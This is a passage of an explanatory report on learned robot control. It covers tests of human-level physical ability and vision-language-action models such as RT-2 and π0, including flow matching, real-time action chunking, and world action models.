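# Robots and human physical action: what learned control can do and what still stands in the way

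## How robots are controlled, and what matching a person would require

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a computer. Robots have welded car bodies and stacked pallets for decades, nearly always by repeating movements that an engineer specified in advance. In robot learning, a field that combines robotics and machine learning, the control program instead learns much of what to do through practice or by copying recordings of people at work. Since 2023 researchers have built such programs on the same kind of models that run chatbots, and several companies now show humanoid robots doing household chores. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can give machines the physical abilities of an ordinary person. The answer depends on how a robot turns what it senses into movement, and on what counts as matching a person.

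### Sensors, joints and the control loop

A robot's body is a chain of rigid parts connected by joints, which motors turn. Each independent way a joint or mechanism can move is one degree of freedom. An elbow that only bends has one. A gripper floating freely in space would have six, three of position and three of rotation, so an arm needs at least six single-axis joints to bring its gripper to any point within reach at any angle. Many arms have a seventh joint, which lets the elbow move out of the way while the gripper stays still. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, hands and sensors.

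An encoder in each joint measures its angle. Cameras supply images, an inertial sensor in a walking robot measures tilt and acceleration, and some robots carry force sensors in the wrists or touch sensors in the fingertips. A computer reads these signals, calculates what each motor should do next, sends the commands and starts again. This cycle is the control loop. For a single joint it often follows a rule that fits on one line:

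motor torque = *a* × (target angle − measured angle) − *b* × (measured speed)

Torque is turning force, and *a* and *b* are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose the elbow is ten degrees short of its target. The *a* term pushes it toward the target, hard at first and more gently as the gap closes, while the *b* term slows the elbow to keep it from swinging past. This loop typically repeats about a thousand times a second. A slower loop sets the target angles, often ten to fifty times a second. Hand-engineered and learned control differ in how this slower loop chooses the targets.

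### Engineered and learned control

In hand-engineered control, a programmer splits a job such as picking up a mug into stages. One routine finds the mug in the camera image and estimates its position and orientation. Others choose where to grip it, calculate the joint angles that would bring the gripper there, and plan a path that avoids collisions. The gripper then closes until a force sensor reaches a preset value. Every stage relies on a model someone has written, such as one of the mug's shape, the arm's length or the friction of the glaze. In a factory where each part arrives in the same place and position, few approaches work better, and engineers can inspect the code line by line when it fails. The approach works much less well on a damp towel, because a towel has no fixed shape and nobody has a simple formula for how it will hang when a gripper lifts one corner.

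Learned control replaces some or all of these stages with a trained function. This function, which roboticists call a policy, maps what the robot senses to what it does next. It is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers.

In imitation learning, a policy is trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task being done. An operator might use hand controllers to steer a robot arm from a distance (teleoperation) and place a mug on a shelf fifty times. If each attempt lasts twenty seconds and the system records twenty moments a second, this produces 20,000 pairs, each linking the sensor readings to the movement the operator commanded at that moment. Training adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded moment is close to the operator's command. The method needs no formula for mugs or towels, but it is prone to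 drift. A small error moves the gripper slightly outside the recorded positions, where the policy's next output is a little worse, and the errors can compound until the mug misses the shelf. Demonstrations in which the operator makes a mistake and corrects it help, because they cover some of the positions that perfect demonstrations leave out.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a demonstration. The textbook example is a cart with a pole hinged upright on top. The policy can push the cart left or right, and it gets one point for every fraction of a second that the pole stays up. At first the pushes are random and the pole falls almost at once. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm makes the pushes that preceded high scores more likely, and over many attempts the policy learns to balance the pole. Formally, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected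 total reward, where later rewards usually count somewhat less than earlier ones.

Thousands of failed attempts would wreck a physical robot, so most of this training happens in simulation. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, described the usual method in a class written up in the venture capital firm Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*. Developers run thousands of simulated robots in parallel and vary friction, mass and gravity between them, so that the policy also copes with real-world conditions. Running such a policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. Reinforcement learning also depends on a score that a computer can calculate. It is easier to score whether a pole is upright than whether a kitchen is clean, which is one reason household work has relied on imitation. The methods work well together, and many developers train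 a policy on demonstrations before improving it by trial and error.

### Moravec's paradox

Engineers have more trouble with a towel than with a chess opening, which most people would not expect. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known description of this mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both so well that they notice no effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are still bad at it.

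Moravec also thought, more specifically, that robots lacked computing power. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he imagined rewiring the neurons that handle vision and movement into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. The rebuilt brain would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times more than early computers, whereas a person doing long division manages about a digit a second. On this view, arithmetic looked easy for machines only because people are so bad at it, and robotics revealed how weak the machines were. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec had expected a thousandfold rise in computing power over the next decade to make "reptile-like sensory and motor competence" possible. Computing power passed that level long ago, but general-purpose household robots did not follow, so it cannot have been the only obstacle. Fan argues that robotics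 lacks data. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but no comparable store of joint positions and contact forces exists.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has tested it, and that a test would require a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which guarantees a negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines. Computer vision was once a standard example of the paradox, until object recognition improved abruptly around 2012 with deep learning, whose main ideas predated Moravec's book. Anyone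 who had used the paradox to rule out that breakthrough would have been wrong, and Narayanan thinks people who use it today to rule out a breakthrough in robotics are taking false comfort.

Narayanan's criticism mainly weakens the paradox as a forecasting rule. It doesn't refute the historical observation that machines played master-level chess well before they could reliably handle the pieces in an ordinary room, or that human effort is a poor guide to engineering effort. His distinction between closed domains, which have fixed rules, and open ones, which don't, also explains what robots can do somewhat better than a distinction between thinking and moving. Robots mastered the welding cell, a closed domain, decades ago, but a stranger's kitchen is an open domain and is still difficult for them.

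### Six measures of physical ability

"Human-level" means little for a robot unless the human and the activity are specified. A sensible reference is an ordinary healthy adult who has had the usual instruction for the task. The comparison uses six measures, which need to be considered separately because robots often improve on one by doing worse on another, and a single overall score would hide these tradeoffs.

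Range of tasks is the number of different jobs that one robot can do without a new program for each. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a demanding standard that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, a system that can be taught "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform". Dexterity is skill in handling objects, including small, soft, slippery and fragile ones, and it depends on fingers and the sense of touch as much as on the policy. Generalisation is how well a robot performs with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. Developers often call such results zero-shot, but the term is informative only if they also specify what was new, since the robot may be doing a familiar task in a new house or a new task in a familiar laboratory.

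Reliability depends on both the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task, and how serious the failures are. The success rate alone treats a dropped sock and a dropped pan of hot oil the same, as one failed trial each. Speed is how long the robot takes to do a job compared with a person. Autonomy is how far the robot can work without anyone steering it, correcting it or resetting the scene between attempts.

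Other work divides the subject differently. Epoch AI, a research institute, assessed robots in industrial, household and navigation tasks by reliability, speed, cost and the ability to adapt to new environments and objects. Cost is not among the six because it has less to do with what a robot can do than with which robots companies will buy. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, whole-body coordination and coordination with people among the milestones still ahead for robot models. This report treats whole-body movement as part of the range of tasks, and an injury to a bystander as the most serious kind of reliability failure.

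Four examples show how far apart the measures can lie.

| Robot | Range | Dexterity | Generalisation | Reliability | Speed | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm that repeats one weld | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, inside its cell |
| Humanoid steered by a remote operator | the operator's | as far as the hands allow | the operator's | varies | usually slower | no |
| Robot that outruns people | no | no | not shown | not shown | yes, at running | depends on the event |
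| Robot that folds four shirts in five | no | in part | not shown | no | not shown | yes, if nobody steps in |

The welding arm works on one seam all day, faster and more consistently than a human welder. If the car body is moved ten centimetres, a basic arm will miss the seam. Knuhtsen, Patel and Ontiveros (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, observe that factory robots stayed single-purpose and thrived only in perfect settings, which amounts to high marks on three measures and none on the other three. Even the arm's autonomy is open to argument, because an engineer wrote out every movement beforehand. A question about robots and Lego on the prediction market Manifold avoids that dispute by ruling out both teleoperation and pre-programming for the set the robot must build.

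When a person steers a humanoid remotely, nearly all the ability is the operator's, so the robot itself does not match a person. Remote steering is still a useful way to test the body separately from the control. If an operator can load a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that job and the robot lacks a policy. Failure is harder to interpret, because the hands may be inadequate or the operator may be struggling with a delayed picture and no sense of touch. A steered robot and an autonomous one can look the same on video, so a demonstration means little until the company states who or what was in control.

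A robot that outruns people has beaten them at one activity, as cars did more than a century ago. Running requires balance and powerful legs, but not the use of hands. Running speed also differs from speed as a measure of ability, which is how long a robot takes to do the jobs people need done.

The shirt-folding robot is the most instructive of the four because it does, without help, something that was out of reach a few years ago. In a load of twenty shirts, it misfolds four on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of folding all twenty correctly is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. A person also misfolds a shirt sometimes, but notices and refolds it. Success with shirts also does not imply success with other chores. A roboticist writing in IEEE Spectrum places basic laundry folding in "a sweet spot given the techniques we have now" and argues that general-purpose robots will need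 new techniques. Small errors matter less with cloth because a grip that lands a centimetre off still holds, nothing breaks, and the robot can pull the sleeve straight and try again. Few of these advantages apply to threading a needle or carrying soup.

### Proposed tests

Several people have proposed a single test of physical ability, as Alan Turing did for conversation. The oldest of the well-known tests grew out of a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who said in an interview that he never expected to see a robot walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 turned the remark into a formal scenario, which the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes. Adams and colleagues adopted the scenario as an equivalent of the Turing test for machines with bodies.

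In the version by Adams and colleagues, the robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. It must ring or knock, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice in different houses. Most other tests lack a human reference like this.

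The coffee test examines generalisation and autonomy closely and dexterity fairly well. It sets no time limit or required success rate, so a robot that took three hours, or that succeeded in one house and failed in the next, might still pass. It also covers only one chore. The designers argued that writing out the movements for every coffee maker and kitchen by hand would cost so much that only a robot with general learning skills could pass, and that such a robot could learn other chores too. According to the Foresight Institute's account, anyone willing to hand-code the skills would do better to build a coffee maker into the robot. This argument was strong in 2009, but imitation learning has weakened it, because a company can now pay for demonstrations of coffee-making in a great many kitchens and train a policy that does that and little else. A pass would still be impressive, but it would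 be weaker evidence that the robot could learn other chores than the designers supposed.

Some sources also treat partial versions of the test as near-passes. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes the test as "substantially approached" and cites the humanoid Figure 01, which operated a pod coffee machine after training on video demonstrations, and a robotic arm at the University of Edinburgh that follows spoken instructions. Operating a coffee machine is one of the easier parts of the test Adams and colleagues described. Most of the generalisation is needed to deal with the householder, search unfamiliar cupboards and carry a full cup to another room.

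Fan's "physical Turing test", the subject of a talk recorded in Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), requires far more range and dexterity than making a cup of coffee. In the version Radical Ventures published, a large party leaves a home in a mess. The owner goes to work and returns to find the house clean and dinner ready, with no clear sign of whether a person or a robot did it. The cleaning involves dozens of different jobs, with glass, food, fabric and furniture, and nobody can script the mess beforehand. The robot has roughly a working day to finish.

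Fan's test doesn't check whether the robot worked autonomously. The owner inspects only the result, and a robot steered all day by a remote operator would leave the same clean house. Unlike Turing's judge, who could question the machine and press on a weak answer, Fan's judge arrives after the work is done. Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* quotes a shorter version of the test from 2026, "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task". This version has the same weakness, and because it leaves out the party, its difficulty depends entirely on the task chosen. One successful evening is also little evidence of reliability, and a household would want to know whether the robot would still succeed on the hundredth.

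Forecasters need wording precise enough to settle a bet, and the site Metaculus included a physical task in its question about the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* mirrors that question and reproduces its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on knowledge and programming benchmarks, and have "general robotic capabilities", which the criteria define by one example. Given human-readable instructions and "appropriate actuators", the system must autonomously and satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from a kit of about 2021, or an equivalent.

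Assembling such a kit is a serious test of dexterity and of following written instructions. The robot must handle small parts precisely through a long sequence of steps, and an early mistake may show only near the end. The test involves no walking, lifting or unfamiliar rooms, and it has no deadline. The phrase about actuators lets a developer choose hands that suit the kit, so the test does not require one body that can do many things. Because the criteria name a particular model, a developer could also train on that exact kit. Manifold's Lego question avoids this by specifying a set of at least 5,000 pieces that has not yet been released.

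A single demonstration is enough to meet the Ferrari requirement. A robot that completes the model in one attempt out of five has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and its developer need publish only the successful one. The question can also resolve without any assembly, through either a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the criteria or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The date on which the question resolves would therefore be weak evidence that robots had matched people at physical work, and forecasts of that date have the same weakness.

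Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, also a copy of a Metaculus question, sets a stricter standard, with numbers for both generalisation and reliability. It requires a robot to cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens that were not part of its training, with a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. Even with no failures, a robot would have to cook about 300 dishes before an observer could be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate was below 1 percent. After only twenty dishes without a failure, the observer could not rule out a failure rate of one in eight at the same level of confidence.

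Some definitions of general AI leave out physical ability. Adams and colleagues describe their final goal as human-level performance across "cognitive and intellectual abilities", and one of their milestones is a virtual student in a real high school class, whose software need not balance a body, avoid obstacles or even process video. Yet their practical target is Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work, much of which is physical. A system could complete the virtual student's coursework and still meet none of the six measures. Two forecasts for "general AI" may therefore differ by many years just because one of them includes physical tasks.

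## Models that turn images and instructions into movement

A policy trained on fifty recordings of someone shelving a mug learns what a mug looks like from those recordings alone, and it does not use the word "mug". A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts instead as a neural network that has already learned, from images and text on the web, to answer questions about pictures. Its developers then train it on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name at Google DeepMind, which still builds VLAs. The company released its most recent one, described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), in November 2026.

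### From camera images to an action chunk

The company Physical Intelligence published the design of its VLA, π0, in unusual detail, and later versions keep the main parts. Each time the model runs, the robot supplies two or three camera images, a written command such as "fold the shirt", and its current joint angles (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). An image encoder, a network that summarises pictures, turns each image into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. These have the same length as the vectors a language model uses for tokens, the short pieces it divides text into, so the model can process patches of a picture and pieces of a sentence as one sequence.

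The sequence enters PaliGemma, an open-source vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. PaliGemma normally writes an answer in words, but π0 uses PaliGemma's internal state instead. As the sequence passes through the network's layers, each vector takes in information from the others through an operation called attention. The vectors for one patch of the image can then represent both a sleeve and the fact that the command concerns it.

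A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, uses this internal state to compute the movements. It can use everything the larger network has computed about the images and the command, but the larger network receives nothing back. This keeps the larger network working on the kind of input it had in its original training, and lets the computer process the images once and reuse the result over several runs of the action expert.

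The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements produced all at once. In π0, a chunk has 50 actions, and each action is a list of 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For a robot with fewer moving parts, the unused positions are zero, so a single model can control robots with different bodies. Computing a chunk on a consumer graphics card takes 73 milliseconds: 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the larger network and 27 for the action expert.

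After the web training, Physical Intelligence trained π0 in two more stages. The first used about 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 broad tasks, including clumsy attempts and recoveries. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model on data from one task or robot. It used examples of the task done well, from 5 hours for the simplest tasks to more than 100 for the hardest. According to Black and colleagues, a model trained only on these polished examples does not reliably recover from mistakes, which is a familiar weakness of imitation learning. The broad first stage is their main remedy.

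### Movements written as text

Brohan and colleagues had RT-2's vision-language model write movements the same way it writes words, instead of adding an action expert. They describe each action with eight numbers: one for whether to stop, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far it opens. They divide the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and use the bin's number. One action in the paper reads "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The 128 means almost no movement in the first direction, if the range of movement is symmetric about zero, and the 255 puts the gripper at one end of its range. A program turns the string back into a command for the arm. When the model is controlling a robot, the software lets it output only valid action tokens.

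This method is attractive because it requires almost no changes to the language model. Training still consists of predicting the next token, so developers can mix robot recordings with web images and captions. Brohan and colleagues found that models trained on this mixture generalised better than those trained on robot data alone, which they attribute to the models retaining more of what they had learned from the web.

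Rounding to 256 bins loses little accuracy. If the range of one step were ten centimetres, each bin would be 0.4 millimetres wide. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because a language model normally produces one token at a time and each token requires another pass through the network. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on specialised chips in a data centre and produced one to three actions a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five a second. These speeds are enough to pick up a can and put it down somewhere else, but not to catch one rolling off the table. Writing out a chunk of 50 actions in this format would take 400 tokens.

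OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, also outputs actions as tokens. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) note that even a version optimised for speed took 321 milliseconds per output on a data-centre graphics chip. A robot that performs 50 actions a second performs 16 in that time.

Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on their own robot data and compared it with π0 on five tasks, including folding a shirt and bagging groceries. π0 scored much higher, even with no more training steps than OpenVLA. Black and colleagues developed π0 and ran the comparison themselves, with ten trials per task and partial credit for unfinished work. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using tokens, because OpenVLA differed from π0 in size and produced no chunks. Other researchers have since found ways to compress a whole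 chunk into tokens, so a token-based model doesn't have to produce one action at a time.

### Flow matching

π0 generates its chunks with flow matching, a method also used to generate images. The obvious alternative would be to train a network to output the demonstrated action directly and penalise it by the square of its error. That goes wrong when people do a task in more than one way. If half the operators steer the gripper to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the output with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the bottle. Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into one plausible chunk, so that some random starting points lead left and others right.

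Training begins with a demonstrated chunk and spoils it with noise:

*X*(τ) = τ × *A* + (1 − τ) × ε

Here *A* is the demonstrated chunk, written as one long list of numbers. ε is a list of the same length filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number τ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mixture, so *X*(0) is pure noise and *X*(1) is the demonstration. As τ rises, *X* moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, always in the direction *A* − ε. The network's job is to predict that direction from the noisy chunk and what the robot senses:

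loss = average of ‖ *v*(*X*(τ), *o*, τ) − (*A* − ε) ‖²

The function *v* is the network, and its output is a direction of movement for every number in the chunk. The observation *o* contains the images, the command and the joint angles. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences, and the average runs over many demonstrations, random draws of ε and values of τ. (The π0 paper prints the target as ε − *A*, but its own sampling rule works only with *A* − ε.)

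When the robot is at work there is no demonstration. The computer draws fresh noise for *X*(0) and repeats one small step:

*X*(τ + δ) = *X*(τ) + δ × *v*(*X*(τ), *o*, τ)

π0 uses a step size δ of 0.1, so it takes ten steps to turn noise into a finished chunk. For example, if the demonstrated value of one number in the chunk is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts this direction correctly at every step, each step adds 0.12, and ten steps move the value from −0.4 to 0.8.

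In practice the early predictions are less certain. Near τ = 0 the noisy chunk could have come from a demonstration on either side of the bottle, so the network predicts an average of the two directions. If the chunk then leans slightly to one side, that side becomes more likely at the next step, and the later steps settle on it. The actions are continuous numbers, so they don't need binning, and the network generates all 50 together instead of one token at a time. Black and colleagues also trained π0 more often on very noisy chunks, reasoning that the hard part for a robot is getting from an image to roughly the right movement.

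### Delay and real-time chunking

At 50 actions a second, each action lasts 20 milliseconds and a chunk of 50 lasts one second. If the computer takes 100 milliseconds to produce a new chunk, the chunk's first five actions are meant for moments that have already passed.

Without chunks, a model that needs 73 milliseconds for each calculation could not supply a new action every 20 milliseconds. With them, the robot always has an action to carry out, but it reacts more slowly. On most of its robots, π0 carries out 25 actions, or half a second of movement, before it takes in new images. If a cup begins to slide just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the robot needs 73 milliseconds to finish the current calculation, 500 to carry out the actions and another 73 to calculate a response. The arms therefore begin to respond about 0.65 seconds after the cup starts to slide.

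Many systems stop the robot while they compute the next chunk. Besides wasting time, the pauses make the arm move differently than in the demonstrations, which puts the policy in situations it did not train on. The computer could instead compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving and switch to it as soon as it is ready. But Black, Galliker and Levine show that the old chunk may be taking the gripper over an obstacle when the new one, generated from different noise, goes under it. Switching abruptly makes the arm jerk. Averaging the two chunks softens the jerk but can send the gripper toward the obstacle.

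Their solution is real-time chunking. With a 50-action chunk and a 100-millisecond delay, it could work as follows:

1. After the robot has carried out 25 actions of the old chunk, the computer starts on a new one, using the latest images.
2. The robot will carry out the next five actions of the old chunk whatever the new images show, so the algorithm fixes these as the first five actions of the new chunk.
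3. The following 20 actions overlap with the rest of the old plan. The algorithm pulls them toward it, strongly at first and then less and less, so they can still change in response to the new images.
4. The last 25 actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the algorithm generates them freely.

The pull happens during flow matching. At each step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares that estimate with the old plan, and adds a correction to the direction *v*. Image software uses the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph so that it matches the surrounding picture.

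Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They ran ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay, 480 in all. The normal delay was about six actions, and in some trials they added 100 or 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With real-time chunking, the robot did as much work per minute with the added delay as without it, whereas pausing between chunks made it steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging made the arms shake so badly under the added delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking's advantage in accuracy was clearest on the candle task, where the robot could not retry a failed step.

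The developers ran these trials themselves. They acknowledge that the corrections raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which adds to the delay the method was meant to handle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) makes the same criticism and moves the adaptation into training. Black, Ren and colleagues at Physical Intelligence had already done this in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025). During training, they leave the first few actions of each chunk free of noise and penalise errors only in the rest, so the network learns to continue from actions it cannot change. On box building and espresso making, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, or from about seven actions to five, with similar success and speed. This version drops the gentler pull on the overlapping actions. *Action-Prior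 Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores it by adding an adjustable stretch between the fixed actions and the free ones.

None of these methods lets the robot respond sooner than its model can compute. The five fixed actions are based on an old image, so if a cup slips during that tenth of a second, the robot can't respond until they are over. Smooth joins between plans do make it practical to replan more often.

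### Slow planners and fast controllers

Larger models tend to generalise better, as the larger version of RT-2 did, but they also take longer to run. Many developers therefore divide the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. This suits physical tasks because some decisions hold for much longer than others. A decision to put the red mug on the top shelf may hold for ten seconds, while the fingers' position relative to the handle changes from moment to moment.

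Some developers make this division inside the VLA. A large component, often called System 2, interprets the scene at a low rate, and a light component, called System 1, turns the latest interpretation into movements. Black, Ren and colleagues give Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1 as examples. The drawbacks are that System 1 has to stay small to be fast, which limits what it can learn, and that the two components need a special training procedure. π0 has a milder form of this division, since its large network runs once for every chunk and its action expert runs ten times.

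The other arrangement uses two separate models that communicate in words. A vision-language model takes the command "clear the table" and the camera image as input, then sends the VLA a smaller instruction such as "pick up the napkin". SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoids use a planner and a VLA in this way. The models Google DeepMind (2026) released in July 2026 use the same arrangement, with a reasoning model for multi-step tasks and separate VLAs for movement, including one small enough to run on the robot.

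Black and colleagues measured how much step-by-step instructions helped π0 clear a table, set one and pack groceries. In some trials they gave the robot only the overall command, and in others a human expert or a vision-language model supplied one step at a time. The expert's instructions improved the results most, and the model's helped less. So, at least in 2024, some of π0's failures on long tasks came from choosing the wrong next step, and a better planner could have prevented them without changes to the arms or the VLA. The instructions helped only because π0 could follow them. A smaller version without the pretrained vision-language model followed instructions poorly and gained nothing overall from the expert.

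### Language models that choose skills or write programs

A general language model can also direct a robot that has no VLA. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots, starts from the observation that such a model knows a lot about chores and nothing about the robot. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Their system, SayCan, gives the language model a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and scores every skill on the list:

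score = (probability that the skill is the right next step) × (probability that the robot can complete it now)

The language model supplies the first probability from the instruction and the steps taken so far. The second comes from reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, its expected reward equals its chance of success, which a network can learn to estimate from the camera image. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, and the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the completed steps and scores all the skills again, until the most probable choice is "done". Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a real kitchen and report that taking the robot's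 chances of success into account nearly doubled performance. The robot's 551 skills covered only 17 objects, and it could not do anything outside that list of skills, whatever the instruction.

*Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, replaced the list with programs. The language model receives a few example commands with matching code, then writes code for a new command. To put an apple to the left of a bowl, the program might call an object detector to locate both, subtract ten centimetres from the bowl's position and call a pick-and-place routine. Code can also contain loops and conditions, so one command can make the robot keep pushing a block until it reaches a line. This is still hand-engineered control, with the language model as the engineer, so the quality of the routines limits how well the program works.

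*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, identifies the same limit. Code consists of separate symbols, whereas movement is continuous and uncertain and depends on the robot's body, its calibration and what it touches. Later systems have tried to narrow this gap with feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several that monitor a program as it runs on the robot and revise it, while earlier systems wrote the program once and did not revise it. Feedback helps the robot detect that it has missed the apple, but the robot still needs a routine to grasp it.

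Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on 30 July 2026, combines these ideas with VLAs. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a model that watches live video, plans a task and hands each step to a tool, such as a VLA, a navigation program or a web search. In one demonstration it used the existing control functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists function calling and code execution among its features, so developers can have it choose skills, as SayCan did, or write programs. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the model outputs only text, so other systems must produce all the movement.

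ER 2's main advance over SayCan is that it checks whether a step has worked. Hansen and Xu tested this by dividing videos of tasks into five levels of progress, from just begun to nearly finished. ER 2 chose the right level only 57.4 percent of the time, though random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. On a test of finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it scored 91.3 percent, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error hardly matters when the robot is deciding whether to move on to the next chore, but in the same time a fast controller carries out 48 actions and a cup can overflow.

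Google also measured how well ER 2 directs a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person steering the robot by remote control, and ER 2 did better than its predecessor with all three. The trials with a person are useful because their results depend mostly on the quality of the plan rather than the robot's skill. All these figures are Google's own. In the model card, Google tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

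### What web data gives a robot, and what it leaves out

RT-2 is still one of the clearest tests of what a robot gains from pretraining on web data, because Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1, an earlier policy trained on the same robot data without a pretrained vision-language model. The two did about equally well on tasks from the training data, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The gap was widest on instructions that drew on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the numeral 3 or a can to the person wearing glasses. On these, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. RT-2 was also far larger, which may account for part of the gain. But size alone was not enough, since a 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch, without the web data, performed very poorly.

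All of these gains concern what to pick up and where to put it. Brohan and colleagues say that web training gave the robot no new motions. RT-2 could choose a rock as a makeshift hammer, but the arm picked it up with a movement already in the robot data. They attribute this to the narrow range of skills in that data, which came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months.

Another reason is the web material itself. A captioned photograph of an egg can teach a model to recognise eggs and associate them with the word "fragile", but it doesn't show how hard to squeeze the shell, how to change the grip if the egg starts to slip, or how many milliseconds the fingers have to respond. A model can learn some of this from robot demonstrations, though these also leave gaps. π0's inputs are images, text and joint angles, with no direct measurement of force or touch, so it has to infer contact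 from how things look and where the joints have stopped. Brohan and colleagues suggest that videos of people could be a source of new skills. Video shows the order and timing of a movement, but not how hard the hand is pressing.

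## Models that predict what their actions will do

A VLA outputs only movements. When π0 produces a chunk that lifts a cup, the chunk doesn't describe where the cup will be a second later. A world action model (WAM) outputs movements and also predicts how the scene will change, usually as a short video of what the robot's cameras should see next. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave this name to a group of existing systems in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* and introduced one of their own, DreamZero. They developed it at Nvidia, which announced GR00T 2, a WAM trained on far more video, in November 2026.

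### World action models, simulators and planners

Other programs also predict what will happen to a scene, but they use the prediction differently.

| Program | Input | Output | Source of the robot's next movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | images, command, joint angles | movements | the output itself |
| Simulator | a scene and a movement | the next state of the scene | a separate policy |
| World model used for planning | a scene and a possible movement | the predicted next state | a search over many possible movements |
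| WAM | images, command, joint angles | movements and future video | the output itself |

Engineers write a simulator's rules by hand, including those for friction and collision, whereas a world model used for planning learns such regularities from recordings. Neither chooses a movement, so V-JEPA 2, a world model that its developers adapted to robots using 62 hours of robot data, needs a planning program to search for movements whose predicted result matches a goal. Ye and colleagues argue that such a search would struggle to keep pace with a moving robot. DreamDojo, another Nvidia-led project, is also a world model. According to VentureBeat, the team trained it on 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view and claims that it generalises well to varied objects and places after further training.

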